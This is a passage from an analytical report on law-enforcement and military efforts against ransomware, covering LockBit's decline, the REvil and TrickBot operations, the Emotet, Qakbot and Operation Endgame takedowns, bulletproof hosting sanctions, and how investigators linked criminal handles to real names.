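The database covered 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025 and listed 75 users, of whom LockBit had labelled 62 "newbie" and only five "verified". It also held 208 negotiation chats, in many of which the victim never replied. Passwords were stored in plain text, though websites normally store only a hash, and some were as weak as "Lockbit123". More than a year after the police had read LockBit's records, any intruder who got into them could still log in as any affiliate.

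The large number of beginners supports the NCA's view that LockBit had lost its better affiliates. But the database included invitations to a cheap programme ($777 to join) that LockBit ran to scout for recruits. If its best affiliates worked through another system, the leak makes the group look weaker than it was.

Castaño and colleagues matched at least seven usernames to affiliates from before Cronos. The true number may well be higher, because anyone whose alias the police had published had a strong reason to change it.

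### LockBit 5.0

In August 2025 LockBitSupp announced on the criminal forum RAMP that the group was getting back to work, and version 5.0 of its ransomware followed in September. It runs on Windows, Linux and ESXi, a system that hosts many virtual machines on one computer. It encrypts faster than earlier versions and gives locked files random extensions so that security software is less likely to recognise them.

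LockBitSupp also tried to return to XSS, a rival forum, but was refused. The refusal may reflect criminals' growing fear of police infiltration, according to an analysis quoted in Computer Weekly's *LockBit 5.0 expands targeting amid ransomware escalation* (2025). But police were not solely responsible for his bad reputation, since XSS had banned him in January 2024, weeks before Cronos, after another criminal accused him of not paying what he owed.

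LockBit has meanwhile become cheap to join. Affiliates paid thousands before Cronos, and version 5.0 requires a deposit of about $500, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). The operators may simply want more recruits, but they would have little reason to cut the price if good affiliates were already eager to join.

In December 2025 more than 110 victims appeared on the new leak site. LeMagIT's *Ransomware : comment LockBit met en scène son retour* (2026) found that only 48 were new. Nearly 40 were already known from the hacked database, and others had appeared on rivals' sites. LeMagIT could date the stolen files with some confidence for 18 of the new victims, and those attacks went back as far as August, so the group had held back several months of victims and published them together. Some of the claims were real, since a company that provides school meals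 in Milan confirmed that it had been attacked.

Check Point Research counted 163 LockBit victims in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth most of any ransomware group, but cautioned that some might be recycled or invented. More than half came in January. Only about a fifth of the victims were American, compared with over half before Cronos, while Italy, Brazil and Turkey made up a larger share. The analysts suspected that the operators were avoiding countries whose police pursue them, though the new affiliates may come from different places. If the analysts are right, some of the attacks that American companies avoided hit companies in other countries instead.

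The recovery did not last. LockBit posted fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026 and was out of the top ten by the third, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, a page that tracks the group's leak site, showed 18 posts in the 30 days to 22 August, under 2% of the 1,042 victims listed by all groups that month.

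Researchers cited by Help Net Security suggested that affiliates who had moved to rivals formed new partnerships there and did not want to come back. The order of events supports this. LockBit replaced its servers within days and brought out new software, so a shortage of either can hardly explain its decline, but it did not win back enough skilled affiliates. The sanctions on Khoroshev may also explain the decline, because a victim who pays LockBit now risks breaking the law in three countries. That would cut affiliates' earnings even if they trusted Khoroshev completely. The messages, the sanctions and the arrests all hit the group within a few months, so nobody can separate their effects cleanly.

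Distrust among criminals can also create new groups. The founder of The Gentlemen, the second most active group in the third quarter of 2026, had once worked with LockBit. He set up his own service after a dispute with Qilin, the market leader, over an unpaid commission of about $48,000.

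## Military and intelligence action: REvil, TrickBot and US Cyber Command

Police forces ran the operations against Hive, ALPHV and LockBit. In 2021 the United States had reportedly also used US Cyber Command, the military's main hacking force, against a Russian-speaking ransomware group called REvil. Cyber Command's leader, General Paul Nakasone, also ran the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence. REvil closed within days of the operation. Most of what the public knows about the operation comes from unnamed officials and from one REvil leader, who described the group's last hours on a criminal forum.

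### The Kaseya key

On 2 July 2021, just before a US holiday weekend, REvil attacked businesses through VSA, a product from the Florida company Kaseya that IT firms use to manage their clients' computers remotely. The group exploited a flaw in VSA to take over customers' servers running the software, then used them to reach the customers' clients. Kaseya counted fewer than 60 affected customers and fewer than 1,500 businesses further down the chain, according to The Record's *Kaseya*. The Moscow Times (2021) reported a ransom demand of $70 million.

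The FBI obtained a master key that could unlock the files of all these victims, but gave it to Kaseya only on 21 July, 19 days after the attack. Slashdot's *Why The FBI Held Back a Ransomware Decryption Key for 19 Days* quotes a Washington Post report in which current and former officials explained the delay. The key came from access to REvil's servers. The FBI held it back, with the agreement of other agencies, because it was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to alert the group. A government assessment had also found the harm less severe than officials first feared.

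FBI director Wray told a Senate committee that the agencies and their allies had made such decisions together, and that testing the key took time. Testing can explain only a small part of the delay. Kaseya hired Emsisoft, a New Zealand security company, which extracted the key from the FBI's material, built a new decryptor and tested it, all within ten minutes. Emsisoft already knew REvil's software, and its technology chief said starting from scratch would have taken about four hours. Kaseya released the tool on 22 July and said it worked on every fully encrypted file and that the company had paid no ransom, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2021).

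The planned operation never took place, because REvil's sites went offline on 13 July. The FBI kept the key for eight more days. It may have expected the group to return. If a foreign service had made the break-in, as officials later said, the FBI may also have needed that service's consent to release the key. Analysts put the avoidable recovery costs in the millions of dollars. In a letter of 29 September, signed by its Democratic chairwoman and its senior Republican, the House Oversight Committee (2021) asked Wray for a briefing on the legal and policy reasons for the delay.

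### July to September: REvil disappears and returns

When REvil's leak and payment sites went down, the cause was unclear, according to CyberScoop's *REvil ransomware gang sites go dark, for reasons that remain unclear*. President Biden had warned Vladimir Putin about ransomware criminals days earlier, so an American attack and Russian pressure both seemed possible. Officials later told the Washington Post that the US government had not intervened.

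In October, REvil gave its own explanation for its two-month closure. It said that a leading member who called himself Unknown had gone silent, and the others took the service offline while they tried to find out whether police had caught him. They eventually presumed that he had died. Alperovitch and Ward (2021) accepted this account in *REvil Is Down—For Now*. However, Reuters reported that Unknown vanished after the sites went down (*Governments turn tables on ransomware gang REvil by pushing it offline*, Arab News, 2021).

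SC Media reported that REvil returned on 11 September by posting proof of new break-ins on its leak site, the Happy Blog. A leader known as 0_neday and others had restored the websites from a backup. According to Reuters' sources, they also restarted internal systems that law enforcement already controlled. The group had relied on a compromised backup, although its own affiliates routinely ruined victims' backups before encrypting anything.

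REvil had good reason to be suspicious. Kaseya had been handing out a universal decryptor since July, so someone outside the group clearly had its key. On 21 September the Washington Post reported that the FBI had got the key from REvil's servers, and Alperovitch and Ward found no sign that REvil noticed. The FBI probably overestimated the risk that releasing the key early would alert the group, though its planners could not have known that in July.

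### October: the leak site

The break-in had also yielded the private keys to REvil's Tor addresses. Slashdot's *A US/Foreign Government Operation Hijacked the Servers of a Major Ransomware Gang* excerpts a Washington Post report in which officials said the FBI had passed what it learned to Cyber Command. According to Alperovitch and Ward, Cyber Command used the keys to put up a copy of the Happy Blog under the same address. The two sites then competed for the address, as the FBI's and ALPHV's would two years later, and visitors could not reach the real one.

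On 17 October 0_neday told the forum that someone had hijacked REvil's domains. The group guessed that its Tor keys had leaked and searched its servers for an intruder. It found nothing and went on supplying decryption keys for victims who had paid. A second search found the intrusion from the summer. 0_neday wrote that the server was compromised and that "they are looking for me", wished everyone luck and left. Soon afterwards REvil stopped recruiting affiliates, negotiating and distributing its malware, ending a comeback that had lasted 36 days.

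Cyber Command did very little damage. REvil kept working after it lost its old address and could have set up a new one for free, as ALPHV later did. Alperovitch and Ward concluded that the hijack mattered because it made the group look for the earlier break-in, which the foreign partner had taken care to hide. Whoever had broken in might know the members' names. Forum posts are weak evidence, since criminals also use them to cover a planned exit. But 0_neday's actions fit the explanation, because he kept working after he lost the site and left when he found the intruder.

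### What officials have confirmed

Reuters first reported a government operation on 21 October 2021, citing three private experts who worked with the United States and one former official. Tom Kellermann, an executive at the software company VMware and an adviser to the US Secret Service, told Reuters on the record that the FBI, Cyber Command, the Secret Service and "like-minded countries" had taken disruptive action against ransomware groups, and that REvil was at the top of the list. The *Washington Post* added the details about Cyber Command in early November, citing several US officials, according to the *Kyiv Post*.

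In December, Nakasone told the New York Times that the military and other parts of government had "taken actions" and "imposed costs" (Riley, *Cyber Command boss acknowledges US military actions against ransomware groups*). A spokesperson confirmed to CNN that Cyber Command had acted against ransomware groups (Lyngaas, *US military's hacking unit publicly acknowledges taking offensive action*). Neither Nakasone nor the spokesperson named a group or described an operation.

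| Claim | Who made it | Official position in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI held back the Kaseya key | Current and former officials, to the Washington Post | The FBI acknowledged it |
| A foreign partner broke into REvil's servers | One unnamed person, to Reuters; US officials, to the Washington Post | No confirmation; the FBI and the White House would not discuss the operation |
| Cyber Command hijacked the leak site | US officials, to the Washington Post; officials briefed on the operation, to the New York Times | No confirmation |
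| Cyber Command has acted against ransomware groups | Nakasone; a Cyber Command spokesperson | Confirmed, with no group named |

The unofficial accounts differ on the date. The New York Times placed the operation in September, according to *U.S. military has acted against ransomware groups, general acknowledges* (2021), while the Washington Post placed it in October. 0_neday's posts support the October date.

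Several reports from that autumn also blamed REvil for the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, though the attackers used DarkSide, a different group's ransomware. Reuters probably caused some of the confusion by writing that "former partners and associates" of REvil were responsible and had developed DarkSide. TechTarget's *International Governments Push REvil Ransomware Group Offline* then linked REvil itself to the pipeline attack, and Slashdot's summary named REvil instead of DarkSide. The Hill's *US, allied nations force REvil ransomware group offline* distinguished the two groups and mentioned a federal warning that DarkSide might have returned as BlackMatter. The Colonial attack helped persuade Washington to use the military against ransomware, so a reader who confuses the two groups could mistake the REvil operation for a response to it.

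### The Russian arrests

In November 2021 the US Justice Department announced charges against two alleged REvil attackers, Yaroslav Vasinskyi and Yevgeniy Polyanin, and the recovery of about $6 million. On 14 January 2022 Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, said it had arrested 14 members of REvil. Officers seized 426 million rubles (about $5.5 million), $600,000, €500,000 and 20 expensive cars, according to Krebs on Security (2022).

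The FSB said it had acted on a request from US authorities, who had named the group's leader and described his part in extorting foreign technology companies. It claimed to have identified REvil's entire membership, according to Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*. Russia had about 100,000 troops near the Ukrainian border at the time and invaded the following month. Many experts saw the arrests as an attempt to ease tension with Washington.

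The Russian charges were narrower than the American complaint. The suspects faced up to seven years for "illegal circulation of means of payment", according to DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang*. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg convicted four of them of that offence, and two of the four also of using and distributing malware, according to Dissent's *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (2024). Their sentences ran from four and a half to six years. In June 2025 a court sentenced four others to five years each for card fraud and released them immediately for time served. That case was unrelated to REvil's well-known ransomware attacks, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025).

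At least eight of the 14 therefore stood trial, and all eight spent years in prison or pre-trial detention. That is more than most ransomware criminals in Russia have suffered. But the courts did not punish them for extorting Kaseya's customers, probably in part because Russian prosecutors lacked evidence from American victims once relations between the two countries had collapsed.

### What a military command can do that police cannot

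Police depend on local courts and hosting companies, and nobody in Russia would search a server on an American judge's order. A military command acts on its own government's authority and needs no warrant to break into or disable a machine in a hostile state.

American commanders gained more freedom to conduct offensive cyber operations in 2018. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, said on a panel with Nakasone that before then it was often harder to get approval for an offensive cyber operation than for a lethal drone strike (U.S. Navy, *CNO Gilday Speaks at Reagan National Defense Forum*, 2021). Kellermann told Reuters that a second change came in 2021, when the Justice Department decided to treat ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure as a national security threat akin to terrorism. That gave the department a legal basis to ask the military and intelligence agencies for help.

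The REvil operation is a weak example of these powers. The FBI hijacked ALPHV's Tor address under a warrant in 2023, so the step that officials attributed to Cyber Command did not require the military. The foreign partner carried out the harder step, the break-in. *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive*, from the British defence think tank RUSI (the Royal United Services Institute), describes how police have also begun to hack across borders. The FBI relies largely on a 2016 change to the rules of criminal procedure, which a defendant might challenge in court, while Britain has a statute that expressly covers hacking by police.

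An operation that disrupts a ransomware group can also cut off a source of evidence. REvil found the foreign partner's access to its servers only because Cyber Command's hijack prompted it to check. If that access had lasted, investigators could have kept gathering information about affiliates and victims, as the FBI did inside Hive for six months. Prosecutors may also struggle to use evidence collected by a spy agency, since a defendant can ask how it was obtained and the agency will not want to answer.

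Military and police hacking both carry diplomatic risk. Criminals hide where their servers are, so an agency may disable a machine in a country that never agreed to the operation. A friendly government would probably forgive the intrusion. Gavin Wilde and Emma Landi, writing for RUSI, warn that a hostile one may not care whether the hackers were police or military, though they still prefer the police to a militarised response. In REvil's case, Russia made its arrests three months after the hijack, so the operation evidently did not end cooperation.

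Lonergan and Zabierek (2021), in *Cyber Command Is in the Ransomware Game—Now What?*, supported military action against the most serious attacks. But they pointed out that the public did not know which legal authority Cyber Command had used, who had approved its operations or how closely Congress had supervised them. They also asked which other missions would suffer, since the same people also defend American elections.

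### TrickBot and quick repair

Cyber Command's first known action of this kind targeted TrickBot shortly before the 2020 presidential election, according to the New York Times account cited in TechRadar's *US military officially confirms action against ransomware groups*. TrickBot was a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver ransomware and other malware. Officials feared that its operators might interfere with the vote.

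Infected machines regularly downloaded from TrickBot's servers a configuration file listing the addresses to contact for instructions. In September 2020 many received a false file that listed 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself, so they stopped receiving the criminals' instructions. TrickBot's operators still had other servers and other infected machines. Officials told the Washington Post at the time that they did not expect to dismantle the network permanently.

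The interruption was short. In The Record's *UK government urged to get on 'forward foot' with ransomware*, Charles Carmakal, technology chief at the security company Mandiant, dates the start of the worst series of attacks on the United States to October 2020, when ransomware forced ambulances to divert from one hospital to another. US agencies warned that month that criminals were using TrickBot to get into hospitals. The operation may still have served its main purpose of protecting an election, because a few weeks of confusion can be enough when the date is known. Hospitals can be attacked at any time.

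### Britain and Australia

Britain created its National Cyber Force in 2020 from parts of GCHQ, its electronic intelligence agency, and the Ministry of Defence. The principles the force published in 2023 include "cognitive" effects, meaning that an operation should change what opponents believe as well as what their machines do. It is hard to say how this has worked against criminals, because there is almost no primary evidence about the force's operations, according to *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a RUSI collection that the force funded.

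In the collection, Monica Kello and Richard Harknett argue that linked campaigns can wear a group down by causing friction. Technical faults slow its work, and members blame each other and lose trust. Their case study, Operation Cronos, fits the argument well, but the National Crime Agency ran it, so the best public evidence for a military doctrine comes from a police operation.

Australia combined police and intelligence agencies from the start. After criminals stole the records of millions of customers of the health insurer Medibank in October 2022, the government set up a permanent team of federal police and the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic spy agency, to hack criminal groups. The directorate reportedly also acted against the Medibank thieves, but too little is public to tell whether that action had more effect than the sanctions Australia later imposed over the theft.

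### Deterring criminals or interrupting them

Nakasone told the 2021 panel that Cyber Command had to operate in cyberspace every day, because its adversaries did, and make their work harder in many small ways. He did not expect to deter ransomware the way nuclear weapons deter war, because this constant activity leaves no yes-or-no threshold. On this view, an operation can be worth doing even if the group repairs the damage within a month, provided another follows.

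"Releasing the hounds" is slang for military or intelligence hacking of ransomware gangs. The conference paper *'Releasing the Hounds?'* (2022) studied DarkSide, REvil and Conti and concluded that cyber operations can disrupt even the most professional groups, including those in safe havens that police cannot reach. Groups that return under a new name still suffer for some time because they have lost servers, people and reputation. The paper did not present such operations as a complete solution.

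Alperovitch and Ward argued that a credible threat of prison outweighs future earnings, especially for criminals who are already rich, and that governments should therefore frighten criminals directly. They suggested texting a criminal a copy of his passport, his travel plans and his home address. The police made a similar threat to LockBit's affiliates in 2024, and many left, but LockBit was still posting victims in late 2026.

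There is also disagreement about whether to take credit. At the 2021 panel Admiral Michael Gilday, the head of the US Navy, saw an advantage in letting adversaries waste effort working out who had attacked them. Gallagher wanted the government to publicise its successes, and doubted that criminal groups were left guessing. REvil's last day partly supports both views. 0_neday did not know who had broken in, and the uncertainty may have frightened him more than a named agency would have. But other gangs could learn from the case only after officials had talked to reporters.

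Carmakal's account suggests that criminals' fear wears off. He thought attacks began to fall in the second half of 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine, and Mandiant saw criminals wondering whether to give up. Few major disruptions followed in 2022, the criminals regained confidence, and attacks later reached record levels. The war and the arrests overlap too closely to separate their effects reliably. Lonergan and Zabierek raised the same difficulty about REvil, DarkSide and BlackMatter. These groups vanished and re-formed, and outsiders could not link the changes to any particular operation.

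Disruption nonetheless became settled policy in the United States. The 2023 national cyber strategy made it one of the main goals, and the Justice Department received more money for it. A new strategy followed in March 2026. American proposals now extend to private companies, including a revival of letters of marque, the licences governments once gave private ships to attack an enemy. In the RUSI collection, Pia Hüsch and Charles Coventry argue that British debate leans too heavily on such ideas, and that narrowly drawn warrants for companies would suit Britain better. Either scheme would put more hackers inside the same criminal networks, where one could expose another's secret access, as Cyber Command did to its foreign partner.

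## Cutting off the suppliers: loaders, access brokers and bulletproof hosts

Most operations described so far targeted one ransomware group at a time, but many of these groups buy services from the same few criminal suppliers. Qakbot, a loader that spread through spam email, gave Conti, REvil, Black Basta and three other groups a way into victims' networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Authorities linked the loaders they attacked in May 2024 to at least 15 ransomware groups, as The Record's *Over 100 malware servers shut down in 'largest ever' operation against botnets* reported.

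Police who disable one supplier can therefore slow several groups at once, including groups whose servers nobody has found. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Hit 'Em Where it Hurts* recommends this approach because gangs reinvest part of their ransoms in hosting and tools. Whether it works depends on how quickly the supplier recovers and how easily its customers can switch to another.

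### Taking over a botnet

Loader operators control botnets, networks of infected computers like TrickBot's. Police who take over the servers that these computers contact for instructions and software can send their own to every infected machine.

In January 2021, authorities from eight countries got into the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers. Emotet's operators ran several hundred servers around the world and sold access to infected machines to other criminals, including those behind TrickBot and the Ryuk ransomware, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how foreign police replaced the Emotet program on servers in their own countries with a file they had written. Infected computers downloaded the file during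 a routine Emotet update, and it cut them off from the criminals. It did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed, such as TrickBot.

Investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers infected with Emotet, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. The police update also made the malware uninstall itself on 25 April, from roughly a million machines according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*.

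Emotet was running again almost ten months after the takedown, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. Its operators had lost their infected machines, but TrickBot, which Emotet had once delivered, now installed Emotet on machines it had already infected. TrickBot had survived Cyber Command's action in 2020, and Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims afterward. By early 2022, Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* was reporting a significant number of new Emotet infections.

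Losing its servers probably did not hurt Emotet's finances much. Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021) cites figures from Britain's National Crime Agency that the group spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure over two years, while $10.5 million passed through its accounts on a single cryptocurrency platform.

The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot in August 2023. It got into the botnet's infrastructure, redirected its traffic through FBI servers and instructed infected computers to download an uninstaller. Agents had found more than 700,000 infected computers, including over 200,000 in the United States. Most owners did not know their computers were infected, so the FBI obtained court orders before deleting anything. Like the Emotet file, the uninstaller left other malware in place.

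The authorities also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. In the 18 months to April 2023, Qakbot's administrators had collected fees on about $58 million in ransoms, according to SC Media's *Qakbot botnet brought down in major global operation led by US*. Officials would not say whether they had arrested anyone. The email security company Proofpoint observed that TA577, a prolific criminal group that had used Qakbot to infect victims, switched to another loader, Pikabot. Police had to act against Qakbot again in May 2025.

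### Operation Endgame

Emotet's return showed the weakness of removing one loader and leaving the others running. Operation Endgame, a series of joint actions that began under German leadership in May 2024, targets several suppliers in each round. The table combines the operation's announcements with press reports, including Nordot's *Four arrested in world’s largest malware network operation, Europol says* for the first round and Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* for the latest. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) lists the targets of the second round.

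| Round | Main targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee | 100 servers, over 2,000 domains, four arrests |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, HijackLoader, DanaBot, TrickBot, WarmCookie | About 300 servers, 650 domains, 20 arrest warrants, €3.5 million in cryptocurrency |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 servers, 20 domains, one arrest |
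| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 servers, 142 domains, 27 million stolen logins, over €41 million in cryptocurrency restricted |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains, over 6 million stolen logins, no arrests announced |

The later rounds also targeted malware other than loaders. StealC and Rhadamanthys are infostealers, which copy saved passwords from a machine so that criminals can sell them. CastleRAT and VenomRAT let an attacker control a computer remotely.

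Gootloader, the loader in the latest round, spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites. The US Justice Department linked it to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, with losses of about $28.8 million, according to Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers*. The department counted at least 25,000 infected computers since 2018, but German investigators spoke of millions worldwide, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*.

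The number of servers taken down in a round is a poor measure of its effect, because criminals can rent replacements cheaply. Seizing money may matter more. Authorities had seized €21.2 million by May 2025. In November 2026 they put the total at more than €270 million, but that figure also includes assets they had only frozen.

### Access brokers

Access brokers sell things like working passwords or control of infected machines, so buyers don't need the skill or patience to break in. Many loader operators are in effect access brokers too. Superstar, who ran SmokeLoader, charged customers to install their malware on machines he had infected. Silent Push's *Operation Endgame Targets SocGholish* describes how SocGholish's operator hacked websites to show visitors fake browser updates, filtered the victims and supplied access to other criminals.

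A broker who only sells access may never contact the victim, so investigators have no ransom note or negotiation to work from, but they can use the supplier's records. Police seized SmokeLoader's database in 2024 and found its customers registered there. A follow-up operation led to five detentions and house searches. Only some of these customers had wanted to deploy ransomware, while others had paid to record keystrokes, spy through webcams or mine cryptocurrency.

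Police can also make stolen logins useless to the brokers who sell them. A stolen login stops working once its owner changes the password, so authorities pass recovered logins to services such as Have I Been Pwned, which warn the owners. The 6.4 million logins recovered in November 2026 came from about 40,000 victims, or some 160 each. Many victims will ignore the warning, and it comes too late for those whose logins a ransomware group has already used.

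### Hosts that ignore the police

Bulletproof hosts rent out servers and ignore abuse complaints and police requests. One of them, Virtualine, told customers on a criminal forum that they could use it for "all illegal/black hat activities" except child abuse material and terrorism. In March 2026 it began selling an extra protection plan. If police made an official request about a customer's server, Virtualine would move the server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026).

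In October 2026 the FBI seized the main domain of Virtualine, a bulletproof host. Dutch police took dozens of physical servers, which ran hundreds of virtual ones, and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers. That data may identify few of them, because such hosts rarely ask for real names (TechRadar, *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service*).

Three ransomware groups, Qilin, DragonForce and INC, paid the bulletproof host Virtualine, according to TRM Labs figures in Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026). But ransomware groups accounted for only 4.8% of its income, and its biggest customer was a drug marketplace, according to CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026). A host like this could lose its ransomware customers and keep most of its income, so pressure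 aimed only at ransomware would give it little reason to close.

Within hours of the seizure, Virtualine said in an open letter on another domain that it could rebrand in a day or less. Under a new name, like any hosting company, it would still need upstream providers, the larger networks that carry its traffic, and an autonomous system number, which identifies its network to others. Parts of Virtualine's network still worked after the seizure, but few other networks had a route to it. The security company Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their autonomous system numbers in the previous 12 months.

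Sanctions also exploit a host's dependence on upstream providers. They forbid companies in the sanctioning country to do business with the host, so an upstream provider there must disconnect it or risk prosecution. Western governments have sanctioned several Russian hosts, including Zservers, Aeza and Media Land. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, which ransomware criminals used for servers and domains, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). Breached.company's *The Bulletproof Fortress* reports that the American sanctions on Media Land also named three executives, three sister companies and cryptocurrency wallets. Naming sister companies makes it harder for a host to continue operating through them, but its owners can still register a new company.

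Stark Industries carried pro-Russian cyberattacks and disinformation and was not mainly a ransomware host, but it shows how a host can survive sanctions. The EU sanctioned it in May 2025, about 12 days after leaked documents named its owners as targets. The owners used the time to transfer the network to a new Dutch company, WorkTitans, according to Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026). The sanctions cut one of Stark's two upstream connections, but the other, through a Dutch provider called MIRhosting, kept the servers online for another year.

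In May 2026 Dutch financial investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested MIRhosting's founder and a man who helped control WorkTitans. They charged both with breaking the sanctions, and neither case has reached a verdict. The sanctions failed to disconnect Stark, but they made supplying it a crime that the Dutch could prosecute without help from Russia.

### How quickly suppliers recover

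Loaders and infostealers usually stay down longer after a takedown than a ransomware group's website does. ALPHV had its site back the same day and LockBit within days. Bumblebee reappeared after four months (heise online, *After Operation Endgame*), DanaBot after six (Paganini, 2025, *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption*) and Emotet after almost ten months. Most of the gap is probably because a loader's operators have to infect new machines, while a ransomware group can put up a new site on a rented server.

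The supplier strategy compares less well if recovery means a return to full strength, because LockBit never regained its old position and Hive did not come back at all. Smeets, Herczeg and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, propose rating severity, scope and signalling value as well as time.

Older research suggests that the method of a takedown matters. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) used download records from 12 million computers to follow three malware operations that authorities had attacked in late 2015. Police used a sinkhole against Dridex, redirecting the criminals' domain names to police servers. Dridex used more and more download servers during the two months of the sinkhole, possibly because police had redirected its command servers but not the machines that delivered the malware. Authorities used seizures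 against the other two, Dorkbot and Upatre, and their activity fell sharply at first. Dorkbot's activity had been erratic all along, so its fall is hard to interpret. An earlier study of spam botnets, cited in the paper, found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks and that the effects of seizures lasted longest.

Hosting is easier to replace. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of police action against services that knock websites offline for a fee, notes that criminals can set up new domains and hosting within hours or days. It also found that such operations had made the services less popular and people more wary of the police.

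Customers can switch suppliers instead of waiting for one to recover. TA577 replaced Qakbot with Pikabot. TA558, the group that used VenomRAT most, had already begun to favour rival programs when police announced the November 2025 takedown, according to Proofpoint's *Security brief*. Rhadamanthys had become a leading infostealer after the previous round of takedowns disrupted its competitors, according to the security non-profit Shadowserver, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*.

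The best evidence for the supplier strategy also comes from Proofpoint. In February 2023, 17% of the email malware campaigns in its data involved malware that Endgame later targeted. By September 2025 the share was 1%. Proofpoint helped with the operation, so it had an interest in a good result. The comparison also starts 15 months before the first round, so some of the fall came from the FBI's Qakbot takedown and some from Pikabot, which vanished from Proofpoint's email data two months before police shut it down. The figures leave out malware that spreads through hacked websites, as SocGholish and Gootloader did.

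Email campaigns fell, but the total number of ransomware victims did not. According to Google Cloud, groups posted a record number of victims on their leak sites in 2025, a year with two Endgame rounds. The number might have been higher without those rounds, but attackers evidently found other ways into victims' networks.

Police can also respond to a quick recovery by acting again sooner. After the June 2026 round, StealC's operators rebuilt their infrastructure, much of it on Virtualine's servers. Police shut down Virtualine in late October and took 102 StealC servers about two weeks later. They announced no arrests in either action, so StealC's operators are presumably free to rebuild again.

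## Naming, charging and sanctioning individuals

Suppliers and leak sites come back because the people who ran them rebuild them, so governments have also gone after individuals. To do that, they need legal names, but ransomware criminals know each other by handles, the invented names they use on forums and in chats. Linking a handle to a legal name can take years.

### From a handle to a legal name

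The steps are easiest to follow in *United States of America v. Rostislav Panev* (2024), a U.S. Justice Department complaint in which an FBI agent set out the evidence against a LockBit programmer living in Israel. The FBI had obtained records from a criminal forum, where one user exchanged private messages with an account called LockBit. In February 2022 LockBit told him that the "builder" in the affiliates' panel urgently needed finishing. The user also gave other forum members his handle on an encrypted messaging service.

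Someone had used that second handle from several internet addresses. On three days in 2021, Panev's iCloud account, which was in his own name, connected from the same address as the handle, within 15 minutes of it. One match could come from shared Wi-Fi or a VPN, which routes many customers' traffic through the same machines. Three matches at three different addresses are harder to explain that way. The agent did not say how the FBI learned which addresses the second handle had used.

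Payment records also linked Panev to LockBit. Cryptocurrency exchanges ask customers for identity papers, and Panev had opened his account with an Israeli driving licence. Between June 2022 and February 2024 the account received about 30 deposits, and the agent estimated his income from LockBit at about $230,000 or more. Each deposit closely followed a payment of almost the same size from LockBit's addresses. On 15 June 2022, for example, 0.238 bitcoin left LockBit and 0.236 reached Panev less than 12 hours later. The agent concluded that LockBit had used a mixer, a service that pools many users' coins to hide which deposit matches which withdrawal, and that the small difference was the mixer's fee. Because Panev received a fixed salary on a fixed schedule, the mixer did little to hide the payments.

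Israeli police searched Panev's home in August 2024. On his computer they found a document with passwords for LockBit's panel, its source code repository and the email account used to register the forum handle. He then admitted working for the group. The search made the case much stronger, but the FBI had already identified him from records held by other people.

Police identified others from LockBit's own servers. According to the U.S. Justice Department's (2024) indictment of the group's leader, he sometimes demanded identity documents from affiliates and kept them on the servers that police later seized. He presumably wanted to keep out informants, but the seizure gave police the affiliates' papers along with lists of their victims.

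### The case against Dmitry Khoroshev

In May 2024, after a countdown on LockBit's site, police identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a 31-year-old from Voronezh. US prosecutors alleged that he had created LockBit and administered it since September 2019, that the group had extorted at least $500 million, and that his 20% share came to at least $100 million. The Panev complaint gives his share as $500 million, which must be a mistake, since that is the total for the whole group.

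LockBitSupp said the authorities had the wrong man. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) tested the claim with public records, starting from an email address in the US sanctions notice. That address had been used to register a website about fabrics, and the phone number in the registration appeared in Russian government documents under Khoroshev's name. The same number was used to register a site selling wooden staircases. An email account at that site had the same password as the address used for more than a dozen forum accounts called NeroWolfe, whose owner sold malware between 2011 and 2015. Someone had also used the NeroWolfe address to open an account in Khoroshev's full name on VKontakte, a Russian social network.

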